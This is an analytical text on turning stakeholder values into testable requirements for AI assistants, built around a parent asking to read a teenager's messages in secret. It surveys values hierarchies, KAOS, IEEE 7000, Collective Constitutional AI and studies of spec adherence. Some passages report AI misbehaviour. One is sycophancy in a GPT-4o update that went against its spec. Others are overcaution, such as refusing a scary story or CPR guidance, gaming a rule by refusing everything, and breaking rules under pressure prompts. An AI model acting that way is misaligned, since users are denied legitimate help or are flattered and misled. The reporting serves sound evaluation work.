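It should also agree on the voting rule before anyone sees the ratings. A developer who already knows the ratings could choose a 10 percent dam to get "help if the teenager knows" or a 5 percent dam to get the alternatives, and describe either result as the participants' decision. Choosing the rule raises the same problem, but people can judge a rule more fairly when they do not yet know whom it will favor. The organizers could then publish the results under several rules, so that readers can see whether the outcome depended on the rule as well as on the participants, as it does here.

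Perhaps some options should not depend on a count. The 2021 paper suggests that ethical theory can provide a check on the preferences of designers or of the most powerful stakeholders. The principle that only a serious danger justifies the intrusion would rule out secret help on an ordinary day, even if a panel of mostly parents liked it. The group would still have to decide what counts as a serious danger, and the parents and teenagers may disagree about that too.

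## Turning values into testable requirements

Testers could not check the assistant against the principle that only a serious danger justifies secretly reading a teenager's messages, because they might disagree about how serious the danger in a given conversation was. Philosophers of technology and requirements engineers have each developed methods for turning such principles into testable requirements, and an engineering standard for doing so has existed since 2021.

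### The values hierarchy

In 2013, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed the values hierarchy, which has values at the top, norms in the middle, and design requirements at the bottom. In housing for laying hens, for example, someone who values animal welfare might accept the norm that hens need enough living space. European Union rules from 1999 turn this norm into a design requirement for one type of cage, at least 750 square centimeters per hen, which an inspector can check with a tape measure.

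Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, calls the move down the hierarchy "specification". He distinguishes it from "conceptualization", which clarifies what a value means largely apart from any particular use. A team can also work up from a requirement by asking what purpose it serves. Suppose the assistant already has a rule against naming people in a screenshot. The group will probably keep the rule if the developer adopted it to protect the friends' privacy, but may want a different one if the purpose was to avoid lawsuits.

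For the parent's request, the hierarchy might look like this:

- Value: the teenager's privacy.
- Norm: a parent should not read a teenager's messages in secret without signs of serious danger.
- Requirement: if a user asks for help reading a teenager's messages in secret, and the conversation contains no danger sign from an agreed list, the assistant gives no instructions for doing so and suggests at least one other way to find out what is wrong.

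The list might include talk of suicide, a threat of violence, and an adult stranger asking for pictures. A tester could write 100 conversations with none of these signs and count the replies that explain how to read the messages. The tester could then write another 100, each with one sign, to check whether the assistant detects it. The group would also have to decide how many failures to accept, since a language model may answer the same request differently each time.

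Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020) applied the hierarchy to AI in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*. At the top they put four values from the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights: human dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity, with dignity as the root of the other three. They chose the Charter because it is the most widely shared set of values that the member states have adopted, and they expect other cultures to choose differently. Starting from the Charter gives a developer a better justification than its own taste, but it does not settle the parent's request, because the Charter protects both private life and the welfare of children.

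In their example, the people affected by a system interpret privacy as informed consent, confidentiality and a right to have data erased. The designers then turn informed consent into a requirement that users actively opt in, and confidentiality into a form of encryption that lets a computer process data without decrypting it. Requirements can also concern people and organizations. For example, a company might have to give teenagers a way to complain.

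Aizenberg and van den Hoven list four ways in which a lower element can serve a higher one. The lower element may be a means to the higher one, a goal that contributes to it, something that makes it possible without contributing directly, or the removal of an obstacle to it. Refusing to explain how to unlock a phone is a means of protecting the teenager's privacy. Advice on starting a conversation removes an obstacle, because a parent who can ask has less reason to spy. Recording such a link gives critics a specific claim to dispute. For example, a youth worker could reply that many frightened parents will take the advice and search the phone anyway.

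None of these links is a logical deduction, as both papers acknowledge, so people who agree on a value can still derive different requirements from it. Van de Poel describes three conceptions of privacy and what each would mean for a health app. The last column of the table extends them to the case of a parent who uploads a group chat.

| Conception of privacy | Health app | Parent who uploads a group chat |
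|---|---|---|
| Secrecy: others do not know the information | Collects as little personal data as possible and deletes it after a time | The assistant declines to interpret the messages |
| Control: people decide who learns what | Lets users choose what to share and change their minds | The assistant helps only if the teenager has agreed |
| Contextual integrity: information goes only where people find it fitting | Builds in norms about who may receive which data | The assistant explains the slang but draws no conclusions about the friends |

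All three are serious accounts of privacy, and the choice among them largely determines how the assistant will behave, so a group that votes for "privacy" and leaves that choice to the developer has decided very little. *Let it RAIN for Social Good* (2022) raises a related objection to methods of this kind, which is that designers must reinterpret the values for each application. This takes considerable expertise and may produce diverse results. A health app needs one interpretation, but a general assistant may need many, such as one for families and another for workplaces.

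The looseness of the links also lets people accept the same requirement for different reasons, as with the mid-level principles that Jacobs and Huldtgren favor. Van de Poel calls this an overlapping consensus, a term from the philosopher John Rawls. A teenager might support a ban on giving unlocking instructions to protect privacy, and the developer might support it because stalkers would ask for the same instructions. The group would need to choose between these reasons only if a case arose in which they led to different answers.

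### Goals, agents and obstacles in KAOS

Requirements engineers build similar trees out of goals. In KAOS, a method that Axel van Lamsweerde and colleagues developed from the early 1990s, an analyst moves down the tree by asking how people could achieve each goal and up by asking why they want it. The analyst marks a goal AND if it needs all of its subgoals, and OR if any one of them is enough. A parent could find out whether a child is in danger by asking the child, asking a teacher or reading the messages, so that goal is marked OR. Asking the child requires both a calm moment and a child who feels safe enough to answer, so it is marked AND.

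The analyst keeps dividing goals until a single agent can take responsibility for each one. An agent may be a program, a device or a person. A goal assigned to the software is a requirement, while a goal assigned to a person is an expectation, because developers can't enforce it in code.

This distinction reveals a problem with the family norm. Call the goal *G*: the assistant helps with secret reading only when there is a real sign of serious danger. The assistant cannot achieve *G* alone, because it sees what the parent types and not what is happening to the child. The analyst has to split the goal in two:

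*R*: The assistant helps with secret reading only when the parent reports a sign of danger.

*E*: Parents report a sign of danger only when it is real.

Together, *R* and *E* guarantee the goal *G* (in logical notation, *R*, *E* ⊨ *G*). A tester can check *R*, but *E* is an expectation about parents.

KAOS analysts then look for obstacles, which are possible conditions that would defeat a goal. The obvious obstacle to *E* is that a parent may lie or exaggerate. Suppose 1,000 parents ask for help with secret reading, and 50 of them have seen a sign of danger. If all 50 report it, and one in ten of the other 950 falsely claims to have seen one, the assistant will receive 145 reports of danger, 95 of them false. It could pass every test of *R* and still give about two-thirds of its help with secret reading to parents the norm was meant to stop.

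An analyst has several standard ways to deal with an obstacle. One is to assign the judgment to a different agent, such as a crisis-line worker who can question the parent. Another is to make the obstacle less likely, perhaps by asking for a screenshot, although a parent could fake one. A third is to change the goal so that a liar would gain little, as in the compromise from the WinWin example, where the assistant would explain messages the parent already had but never help anyone get past a lock.

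The third response is probably the best for a system that cannot check anyone's story, but a parent whose missing child left a locked phone behind would have to wait for the police. It also changes the moral rule. The group had accepted that a serious danger could justify secret reading, and under the new requirement the assistant would not help with that even in an emergency. An engineer who made this change alone, as a technical repair, would be overruling the group, so the engineer should take the obstacle and the proposed solution back to the participants.

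In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) represent human values as goals in a goal model, beside the system's ordinary functions, and turn them into rules that software can check for conflicts. They demonstrate the approach on a network of medical body sensors. For the assistant, such a check could reveal that "never explain how to read messages in secret" conflicts with "give a parent who reports danger whatever help they ask for", but not that the group had forgotten to list bullying as a danger.

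### Softgoals and dependencies

Engineers call a goal a softgoal when there is no point at which a system has fully achieved it. Tact is an example, because an assistant can be more or less tactful. In the 1990s, Lawrence Chung, John Mylopoulos and colleagues in Toronto developed the non-functional requirements (NFR) framework to handle softgoals. The analyst records whether each design choice would make, help, hurt or break a softgoal, then looks for a combination of choices that serves all the softgoals well enough.

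Asking a parent "Does your child know you have these messages?" might help the teenager's privacy and hurt the parent's sense of being trusted. The framework lets the analyst record both effects without giving tact a numerical score. But "help" and "hurt" are judgments, and a parent and a teenager might fill in the same diagram differently. Comparing their versions would be a good use of the method in a deliberation.

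Eric Yu, also in Toronto, developed a related method called i* in the mid-1990s. It maps who depends on whom, and for what. The friend depends on the teenager to keep a secret, and the teenager depends on the parent not to look. If the assistant helps the parent look, the friend loses that secrecy, even though nobody in the conversation has mentioned a friend. This may be the most useful of the three methods for the family group, because it can show who would be exposed before anyone proposes a rule. Someone would probably have to redraw the diagrams for 15-year-olds, since the notation is better suited to analysts.

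### IEEE 7000

The engineering association IEEE began work in 2016 on a standard procedure for turning values into requirements. According to Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000*, the working group answered more than a thousand comments in three ballots before IEEE approved the seventh draft in June 2021. ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) adopted the standard internationally as 24748-7000. The standard has four main processes and a fifth, transparency management, that runs alongside them.

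The organization begins with a concept of operations, which describes what the system will do, where it will do it, and whom it will affect. For the parent's request, this would cover the assistant, the family, the friends and the services a worried parent might call.

The organization next draws out and ranks values by examining the system from the standpoint of several ethical theories. A utilitarian looks for benefits and harms, such as a child rescued or humiliated. A virtue ethicist might ask whether parents who can check every message become less patient. Someone concerned with duties might ask who is obliged to keep the friend's secret. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) argues for starting from values instead of existing social norms because people need positive values to identify good norms.

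The third process turns the leading values into ethical value requirements, which may be technical or organizational. The family norm could become one such requirement. The fourth process, risk-based design, identifies ways the system might violate these requirements and adds more detailed ones to prevent this. The parent's false claim of danger would come up here, much as it does in an obstacle analysis.

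Throughout, the organization keeps records that make the requirements traceable, so that a reader can follow each one back to its source and forward to the part of the system that meets it. The records include a register of values and a public statement of the organization's ethical policy. IEEE (2021) describes tracing values from the concept of operations through the requirements to the design. The link back to the source matters most for deliberation. In 1994 Orlena Gotel and Anthony Finkelstein found that most of the problems practitioners blamed on poor traceability came from not knowing where requirements came from. A developer who doesn't know why the rule about danger signs exists may delete it to make the assistant sound friendlier.

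Several organizations have used the standard or the method built on it. Vienna announced in 2024 that it would apply the method to its city web portal, an Austrian training provider used it to assess new business software, and a European project used it to examine cultured meat. These examples show that the procedure can work outside a university, but they include no comparison with the results of ordinary development.

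*Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) tested ethical theories as a way to find values and concluded that different theories encourage different perspectives on a technology. This supports using more than one theory, but it also means the list of values depends on which theories the organization uses. Ranking is another weak point, because the standard calls for priorities among values but leaves the organization to set them. Giesbers, Rijswijk and colleagues report a similar difficulty in *A robot with human values*, which applied value-sensitive design to a farming and food robot. The approach broadened the engineers' view of non-technical requirements, but a lack of clarity about conflicting values limited its use.

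IEEE's summary refers to communication with "selected stakeholders". A company could select mainly parents, rank the teenager's privacy below customer satisfaction, carefully record these choices and still have followed the procedure. If it published the records, outsiders could see what it had done and object to it. They can't do that when a behavior document gives a rule without its history.

### A lung-disease app and a wildfire app

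Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organization, noticed that the values hierarchy came with little practical guidance on how to fill it in with stakeholders, so they developed a method and presented it at AIES, an AI ethics conference, in 2025. *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, by Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues, describes a trial of the method on Aerial, an app for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The app estimates the risk of a flare-up from a 12-item questionnaire and readings from three sensors, then gives advice ranging from breathing exercises to contacting a doctor at once.

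The researchers first talked with two patients, a family doctor, a doctor's assistant and a pharmacist, and wrote three short stories about the dilemmas these people described. Three people from the researchers' own institute then spent two hours discussing what the app should do in each story. For instance, they debated whether it should send a smoker with worse symptoms to the doctor more often than a non-smoker. The researchers drew ten values from the discussion and chose three to specify: patient autonomy, patient well-being and pressure on healthcare. They used published research to break these into measurable factors such as pain, stress and social support.

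A second workshop brought together a pharmacist, a pediatric nurse, and a rehabilitation doctor who has COPD. They chose the factors that mattered most and placed colored chips on five-point scales to show which advice would be acceptable at each level. Green meant care at home without medication, yellow meant medication at home, and red meant contacting a professional that day. They decided that if two factors led to different advice, the app should give the more cautious of the two. They also agreed that staff shortages should not limit a patient's care.

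The chips produced much more definite answers than a general discussion of well-being would have, and the participants could correct the researchers. The participants considered pain less relevant to this disease and added shortness of breath on a blank card. It had no scale, so the group used the one for urgency. The participants thought shortness of breath and urgency overlapped strongly, which may be true, but the app is supposed to work out how urgent a case is. A rule that recommends a doctor when urgency is high leaves much of that question unanswered.

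The decision about staff shortages also came from three health professionals. An insurer, or a patient waiting weeks for an appointment, might have given more weight to pressure on healthcare, one of the three values considered. Ziegfeld and colleagues present the results as a demonstration of the method and say that future tests need more representative participants. They report no change to the app and leave open how to convert the acceptable ranges into a mathematical model.

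In *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints*, Sadat Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues (2026) studied a phone app that had not yet been built, which would estimate a home's wildfire risk from photographs and other data. Thirty residents of Los Angeles County answered a survey, and seven of them also attended a 90-minute online town hall. The participants saw sketches of eight screens, including a sample score of 72 out of 100 with an uncertainty of 10 points either way. The January 2025 fires in Altadena and Pacific Palisades prompted the study, but none of the 30 residents lived in either place.

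The researchers turned the responses into a table they call the AI Value Map. Each of its nine rows names a value, summarizes what participants said, states design requirements and describes what could go wrong without them. Of the 28 people who answered the relevant question, 18 were worried about privacy or data security, and one resident feared that the app might sell their information to insurers. The corresponding requirements include controls for permanently deleting stored photographs and a ban on sharing data with any third party without separate consent. A tester could check both of these, but the requirement to explain each risk factor "in plain language" would need to be made more specific, for example by testing whether residents can describe their own score correctly.

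Because the map puts the evidence next to the requirement, a reader can also see where the meaning changed. Residents at the town hall worried that the assessment might overlook wind. The designers were required to provide current local risk information, and to distinguish the factors in the score from changing outside conditions that it leaves out. An app that displayed a wind warning but ignored wind in its score could satisfy both requirements. There may be good technical reasons to leave wind out of the score, since a photograph of a house can't show tomorrow's wind. But the residents had asked for a better assessment, and the second requirement instead gives them a clearer account of its limits.

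No model existed during the study, so the requirements have not yet shaped a working system. Sadat Hosseini and colleagues call them provisional and plan to refine them with residents and test them on a prototype. They wrote the requirements themselves, as designers usually do. Herrmann and colleagues argue that stakeholders should define what a value means in context instead of having designers interpret it for them. *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework* (2023) proposes a compromise for chatbots and similar systems. Outside stakeholders sort the values while the development team drafts requirements, then everyone meets to add requirements and revise the drafts to state which value each one protects. At such a meeting, a resident could have asked how the requirements dealt with wind.

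### When the measure replaces the value

Once a requirement has a number attached, a team may start working toward the number. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, warn of "brittle proxies", measures that look rigorous but drift away from what they are supposed to capture. In their example, a publicly owned railway wants to use AI to screen job applicants. One concern is whether the tool shifts liability to frontline workers, which they file under "accountability". Because that heading leaves out the workers, a later evaluator who saw only the heading could measure whether the software keeps good logs and never check who bears the liability. Holmes and colleagues guard against this by keeping the original concern beside the heading and the proposed indicators.

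They also distinguish between what an evaluator can learn from a model's outputs and what requires observing people who use it. An evaluator can tell from the outputs whether the assistant gives unlocking instructions, but would have to talk to teenagers to find out whether they have stopped confiding in one another because they expect parents to read everything.

*Governance by Glass-Box* (2019) relies on the first kind of evidence. Designers translate values into norms, and then into requirements that concern only a system's inputs and outputs, so that observers can trace its behavior back to the values. This suits language models, because nobody can point to the part of the model that implements a rule about parents. But the method treats fulfilling a norm as adhering to the value, which is safe only if the norm captures everything that matters about the value. *Let it RAIN for Social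 Good* similarly concedes that focusing on measurable requirements limits the check to technical compliance.

Aizenberg and van den Hoven give an example of what such a check can miss. A university could automate academic advice with software that recommends courses matching a student's grades and interests. The recommendations might be accurate, but the student would lose a conversation with a counselor who could suggest something unexpected or notice that the student was anxious. Similarly, an assistant that explained every slang word correctly could remove a parent's reason to ask their child what the words mean.

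An assistant could pass the test of giving no instructions for secret reading by refusing every request about a teenager's messages and adding a stock sentence about talking to the child. The parent might then install a commercial spying app, and the teenager would have less privacy than before. More test cases would help, but the group cannot foresee every way a reply could meet a requirement's wording but defeat its purpose. The developer could give testers the value and norm behind each requirement and let them flag replies that meet the requirement but violate the norm. The group could then look at those replies first.

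## Getting a trained model to follow the specification

When a programmer implements a requirement in ordinary software, a reviewer can usually find the code that meets it. For example, if an account must lock after five failed login attempts, the programmer writes a counter and a condition, and anyone who wants a limit of three can change one number.

A language model has no such line for the family rule. Its replies depend on billions of weights, which are numbers that training gradually adjusts to make some replies more likely than others. The developer first has to turn the rule into training material, such as sample replies, ratings or critiques. After training, the developer has to observe the model to find out what it learned, including how it handles situations that the material didn't cover.

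### How a behavior document enters training

The usual method of training on annotators' comparisons, which Arzberger and colleagues criticize, requires no written principles. Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, replaces part of the annotators' work with written principles. During training, the model uses these principles to criticize and revise its own replies (Fortune, 2026), and a grader model decides which of two replies fits a principle better.

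*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behavior. Anthropic explained on its website that it uses the constitution at various stages of training and that Claude produces many kinds of training material from it. These include texts that help the model learn the document, conversations to which the document might apply, replies that agree with it, and rankings of possible replies.

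For the family rule, Claude might write several hundred conversations in which a parent asks about a teenager's messages, draft a few replies to each, and rank them. Claude would be interpreting the rule as it produced the training data. If every parent it invented were calm and honest, the data would not include the furious father the teenagers' advocate described.

Anthropic now gives reasons for its principles. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company does this because it wants models to apply broad principles in new situations instead of following specific rules mechanically. *C3AI* (2025) summarizes earlier Anthropic research, which found that a few general principles produced fairly harmless assistants, while specific principles helped to steer finer details of behavior. So it would help for the family group to supply both its rule and its reasons. But a broad principle can influence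 replies to thousands of unrelated requests, which makes it harder to tell which sentence of the document produced a given reply.

There is some evidence that a model can retain the text of a specification used in its training. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that in late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite at length a document about its values. The document was not in the system prompt, the instructions a developer supplies at the start of a conversation, and Anthropic confirmed that it had used the text in training. The model's ability to recite the document does not show that it follows it.

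OpenAI has a related method, deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall the relevant policy and reason about it before answering. But other parts of training can easily override a specification. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI attributed the change to how it had weighted feedback signals.

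### The public constitution of 2023

Anthropic has put principles from the public through this whole process once, in an experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP). CIP had been running what it calls Alignment Assemblies to bring public input into AI development. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) describes the experiment, and Huang, Liao and colleagues give a fuller account in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). Both accounts are unusually frank about the choices staff made.

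The organizers considered recruiting through social media or groups for minorities in AI, but settled on a sample of 1,002 American adults that was representative by age, gender, income and region. They could not balance it by race because the survey company did not track race. They also required participants to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months, because pilot participants recruited without this filter had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But hearing of a product is a much weaker condition than reading about it and recently discussing it. The filter probably removed many people whom AI affects but who don't follow the news about it.

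Participants used the consultation website Polis and had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, but could not discuss each other's reasons, so the experiment was closer to a vote on written proposals than to a deliberation.

The organizers supplied 21 opening statements as examples. They based seven of them on the principles Anthropic's staff had already written for Claude, which the researchers call the Standard constitution. Huang and colleagues think the examples probably made no material difference, because only early voters were more likely to see them. But at least five of the seven reappear in the final document in nearly the same words, which is some reason to doubt this. One of these, about respecting the human rights to freedom and fair treatment, is Anthropic's first example of a public principle that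 resembles its own. Participants endorsed it, but the resemblance is unsurprising because the organizers had taken the idea from Anthropic's list.

CIP alone moderated the statements and kept 275. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks, and proposals it considered irrelevant or technically infeasible. One such proposal was that the AI should report illegal activity, which a chatbot in 2023 could not do. An assistant that can send email can do this, so moderators today would have to put the proposal to a vote or find another reason to reject it.

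The researchers ranked the remaining statements by the Polis score, which favors agreement across opinion groups. To set a cutoff, they counted 95 distinct ideas in the Standard constitution and took the highest-ranked public statements until these also contained 95. This put the cutoff at 0.723, slightly above the median score of 0.70. Participants agreed on most statements, with a median gap of 75 percentage points between the shares who agreed and disagreed. Much of this agreement concerned rules that few people would oppose, such as that an AI should be respectful. A statement that put the common good above individual preferences missed the cutoff, as did one that put individual liberty above collective welfare, so the finished constitution gives no guidance on this question, which divided the participants.

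Staff then merged similar statements and ended with 75 principles, compared with 58 in the Standard constitution. They did not want an idea to gain extra weight merely because several people had submitted it independently. Such an idea arguably deserves extra weight, and Anthropic says it is unsure whether merging was the right choice.

Constitutional AI compares pairs of replies, so staff also had to reword each statement as an instruction for choosing between two replies. One participant wrote "Never sexually harass," which the moderators expanded to a rule that the AI should never sexually harass users. Under the final principle, the grader must choose the reply "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users." This changes an absolute ban into a comparison based on how users would view the replies, and the grader must still choose one even if both amount to harassment.

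About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped, by the researchers' count. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described behavior to encourage rather than behavior to avoid.

### Training and results

Anthropic trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the other data, the number of training steps and the random seeds. Any systematic difference between the models should therefore come from the constitutions.

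The models still depended on choices that the public had not voted on. Anthropic used its existing set of prompts to train both, and later called this a likely mistake because some public principles may not have been relevant to any of the prompts. A principle about disability, for example, can have little effect if no training conversation touches on disability. Early versions of both models also responded to "hey" by apologizing for their previous harmful replies. Staff fixed this by giving less weight to the harmlessness data. That weight probably affected ordinary conversations more than many of the principles did.

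| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating (Elo) | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Harmlessness rating (Elo) | 0.0 | 22.0 |

In Elo, a rating system from chess, a 22-point gap means the higher-rated model wins about 53 of 100 comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this gap only just statistically significant and read it as a slight advantage for the Standard model, although they label the score "harmfulness" in their table. Anthropic had earlier reported no significant difference.

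The clearest result came from BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. The Public model showed less bias in all nine categories, and the improvement was especially large for disability. Its principles' emphasis on accessibility is a plausible explanation, but the researchers did not train a model without those principles to check. On a test of political opinions, both models' answers were slightly closer to liberals' than to conservatives'. The Public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to every political group's than the other model's were, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

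None of these tests measured whether the model followed its constitution. The only evidence on this comes from example replies to prompts that two of the researchers designed to bring out differences between the models. The public constitution included a principle to choose the reply that is "least scary." When asked for a very scary story about death, the Public model declined, while the Standard model began one about a girl alone in a house at night. Another principle favored replies that indicate learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model said that it was continuously learning and improving, while the Standard model correctly said that its knowledge came from its initial training.

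In both cases the model's reply can be traced to a participant's wish, but it is doubtful that anyone wanted these replies. The person who asked for an AI that isn't scary was probably not thinking of ghost stories. Huang and colleagues recommend that future work show participants sample replies before they vote. Doing so here might have revealed the problem, much as the typographers in UTOPIA found problems by using mock-ups.

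The constitution would not have settled the parent's request either. One principle favors the reply that "least invades privacy," another favors the most helpful reply, and a third discourages letting someone come to harm through inaction. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such conflicts to the model.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the experiment as pointing toward more democratic alignment but cautions that it involves a kind of majority rule. The caution is partly right, because the Polis score protected the smaller of the two opinion groups the software found but gave no special protection to a minority within either group.

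Anthropic has made limited use of public input since. In 2024 it added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models and credited this research. The 2026 constitution, by Askell and colleagues, lists five people, several Claude models and many other contributors as authors. Its acknowledgments include colleagues and external reviewers but don't mention a public process.

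### How well models follow their documents

Researchers began to measure adherence systematically in 2025. Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers with 2,360 prompts, 20 for each of 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their main measure, which was deliberately lenient, was how often a developer's model satisfied that developer's own document when the same model acted as judge. Anthropic's model did so in 82 percent of cases, OpenAI's in 76 percent and Google's in 64 percent. These figures do not show how often the models break rules in ordinary use, because the prompts were chosen to produce a range of good and bad replies. Google's figure is also based on a set of rules from 2022 for a research chatbot called Sparrow.

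Some low scores reflected badly worded rules. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model was supposed to help prevent imminent harm, but also to offer a disclaimer and only generic advice. When models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked the replies as violations, although CPR might save the person's life. A developer who trained against those judgments would teach the model to withhold CPR instructions. The family rule could fail in the same way if it barred the assistant from ever mentioning a friend's secret and the secret was a suicide attempt.

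Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such faults on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They had language models write more than 300,000 requests that each set two values against each other, and collected replies from 12 models. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favored each value. The researchers then looked for requests on which the scores varied widely, reasoning that models trained on a clear document should behave alike. In more than 70,000 cases, most of the models diverged substantially.

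Zhang and colleagues next checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five broke its rules on 1.1 percent of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1 percent of requests where the models disagreed strongly. If five quite different replies all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable reply. For example, models were supposed to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid helping with harm. Refusing a risky request that might serve legitimate research could violate the first rule, and answering it could violate the second. The researchers call this a contradiction. A reader could instead treat the safety rule as an exception to the other, but the Spec would then need to state that exception.

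The judges also disagreed. Three models assessed 5,000 replies and flagged 48, 36 and 37 percent of them as problematic. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the curriculum because it contained no false statements, but another rejected it because leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate. The disagreement showed that the document's writers needed to decide whether such omissions are acceptable.

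Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, asked whether models follow their own developer's document better than a competitor's. They extracted rules from Claude's constitution and the December 2025 Model Spec and wrote four prompts for each rule, ranging from a plain request to an attempt to pressure the model into breaking it. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the replies. On their own developer's rules that used "must" or similar terms, Claude Haiku broke the rule in 0 of 88 tests, Claude Sonnet in 3 of 87, and GPT-4o in 58 of 160.

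GPT-4o was at a disadvantage because it was sixteen months older than the edition of the Spec used in the test. GPT-5.5, which came out after that edition, broke 31.7 percent of the Spec's strict rules on a matched set of plain and high-pressure prompts, compared with 41.5 percent for GPT-4o. But the two Claude models, which OpenAI did not train, broke only 22 and 23 percent.

A different judge could change the figures considerably. When the researchers rescored a sample, GPT-4o's violation rate was 35 percent with the original judge, and 22.5 and 42.5 percent with two others. The ranking of the models hardly changed. The method may also exaggerate violations, because the extracted rules sometimes lost their qualifications. For example, a family rule that lost the words "without signs of serious danger" would apply even when there were such signs.

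Rhodes and Singer also used three unrelated models to estimate how difficult each document was to follow. After they adjusted for this, Haiku and Sonnet did 3.8 and 2.5 points better than expected on Anthropic's document, and GPT-4o did 2.7 points worse than expected on OpenAI's. All three differences were small enough to be due to chance. A high score on a document is therefore weak evidence that the document produced the behavior. The documents could still have an effect that this comparison misses, since the companies train for many of the same things, such as honesty.

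More distinctive rules give better evidence of training's effect. Under the Model Spec that Ahmed and colleagues tested, refusals should be about one sentence long and not preachy. GPT models mostly complied. Claude models often gave long explanations, even though they followed the Spec better overall. OpenAI's training evidently produced the GPT models' refusal style, whether the rule was written first or described a habit the company already wanted.

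### Testing the family rule

Suppose the developer trains a model on the family rule and runs the test the requirement called for, using 100 conversations without a danger sign and 100 with one. The model passes 190 of the 200.

The observed pass rate is 95 percent, but another 200 conversations of the same kind might give a slightly different figure. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval. For a pass rate *p* in *n* tests, one standard version, the Wilson interval, is

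(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for an interval with 95 percent confidence. Here it runs from about 91 to 97 percent. If 10,000 parents made similar requests, the assistant might therefore mishandle anywhere from about 270 to 900 of them.

The total also doesn't show which rule the model broke. If all ten failures occurred in the conversations without danger signs, the assistant helped one parent in ten to spy on a child without good reason, and the pass rate for that half would be 90 percent, with an interval from about 83 to 94 percent. If all ten occurred in the other half, the assistant missed signs that a child was in danger. The family group might accept one of these results and reject the other, so the developer should report the results for each half separately.

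The interval covers only conversations like those in the test. The formula assumes that the 200 conversations are an independent random sample of those the developer cares about. If the testers wrote 20 situations and reworded each ten times, they learned less than they would have from 200 separate situations. If they wrote only in English and had each parent ask once, the interval doesn't cover conversations in Spanish or conversations in which a parent argues for half an hour.

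Long conversations are a known difficulty. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behavior in conversations with AI, compared 15 models on opening messages and on longer exchanges. The rank correlation between their violation rates was 0.73, where 1 would mean the models ranked in the same order both times. A model that does well on first replies will therefore probably do fairly well later, but developers can't assume it will. Pressure to break the rules can also lower compliance. In Rhodes and Singer's study, GPT-4o's compliance score was 21 points lower under such pressure than on plain requests, while the Claude models' scores hardly changed.

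Someone must also decide what counts as a pass. If the developer uses a language model as judge, the 95 percent figure partly depends on how that model interprets "danger" and "instructions." To check this, the group could have a parent and a teenager independently mark a sample of the replies, then compare their marks with the model's.

### Traceability after training

With good records, a teenager who had objected to secret monitoring could trace her objection to the norm, the requirement and the sentence in the behavior document. Training doesn't break these links. The published data from the 2023 experiment let outsiders see how staff reworded a participant's statement and criticize them for it. The developer could also label each training conversation with the rule it was meant to teach, although outsiders would need access to those labels to check them.

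Engineers can normally trace a requirement to the part of the system that meets it, but a developer can't do this with a trained model. Training on the family rule changes the same weights as training on honesty, politeness and thousands of other things, so the developer has no separate component to show her. The developer could train a second model without the rule and compare the two, as Anthropic did with whole constitutions. This would give good evidence of what the rule changed, but repeating it for every rule would be expensive. A cheaper option is to put the rule in the model's instructions and compare its replies with and without it, though this shows the effect of the instruction and not of training.

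The requirement is also still linked to the test results, though more weakly than for a program that locks accounts. If the assistant later tells a parent how to get into her phone, she can use the records to show that the reply broke the rule. The developer can add her case to the tests and retrain the model, but may never be able to tell her why the model gave that reply.

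## Giving participants power over the result

Even if the family group has a testable rule and a record of the reasons for it, the developer could still drop the rule the following week, and neither the teenagers nor their parents could prevent that. Employers in the 1970s had much the same freedom over the machines they installed, and the early Scandinavian projects responded by trying to strengthen the unions.

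### The metalworkers' project and DEMOS

The first of these projects began with a resolution that the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union passed at its annual meeting in 1970. From January 1971 until the first half of 1973, researchers worked with the union to study new technology from the workers' point of view. *User Participation and Democracy* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1995) describes the aim as an action plan that would strengthen the workers' position when employers introduced computers.

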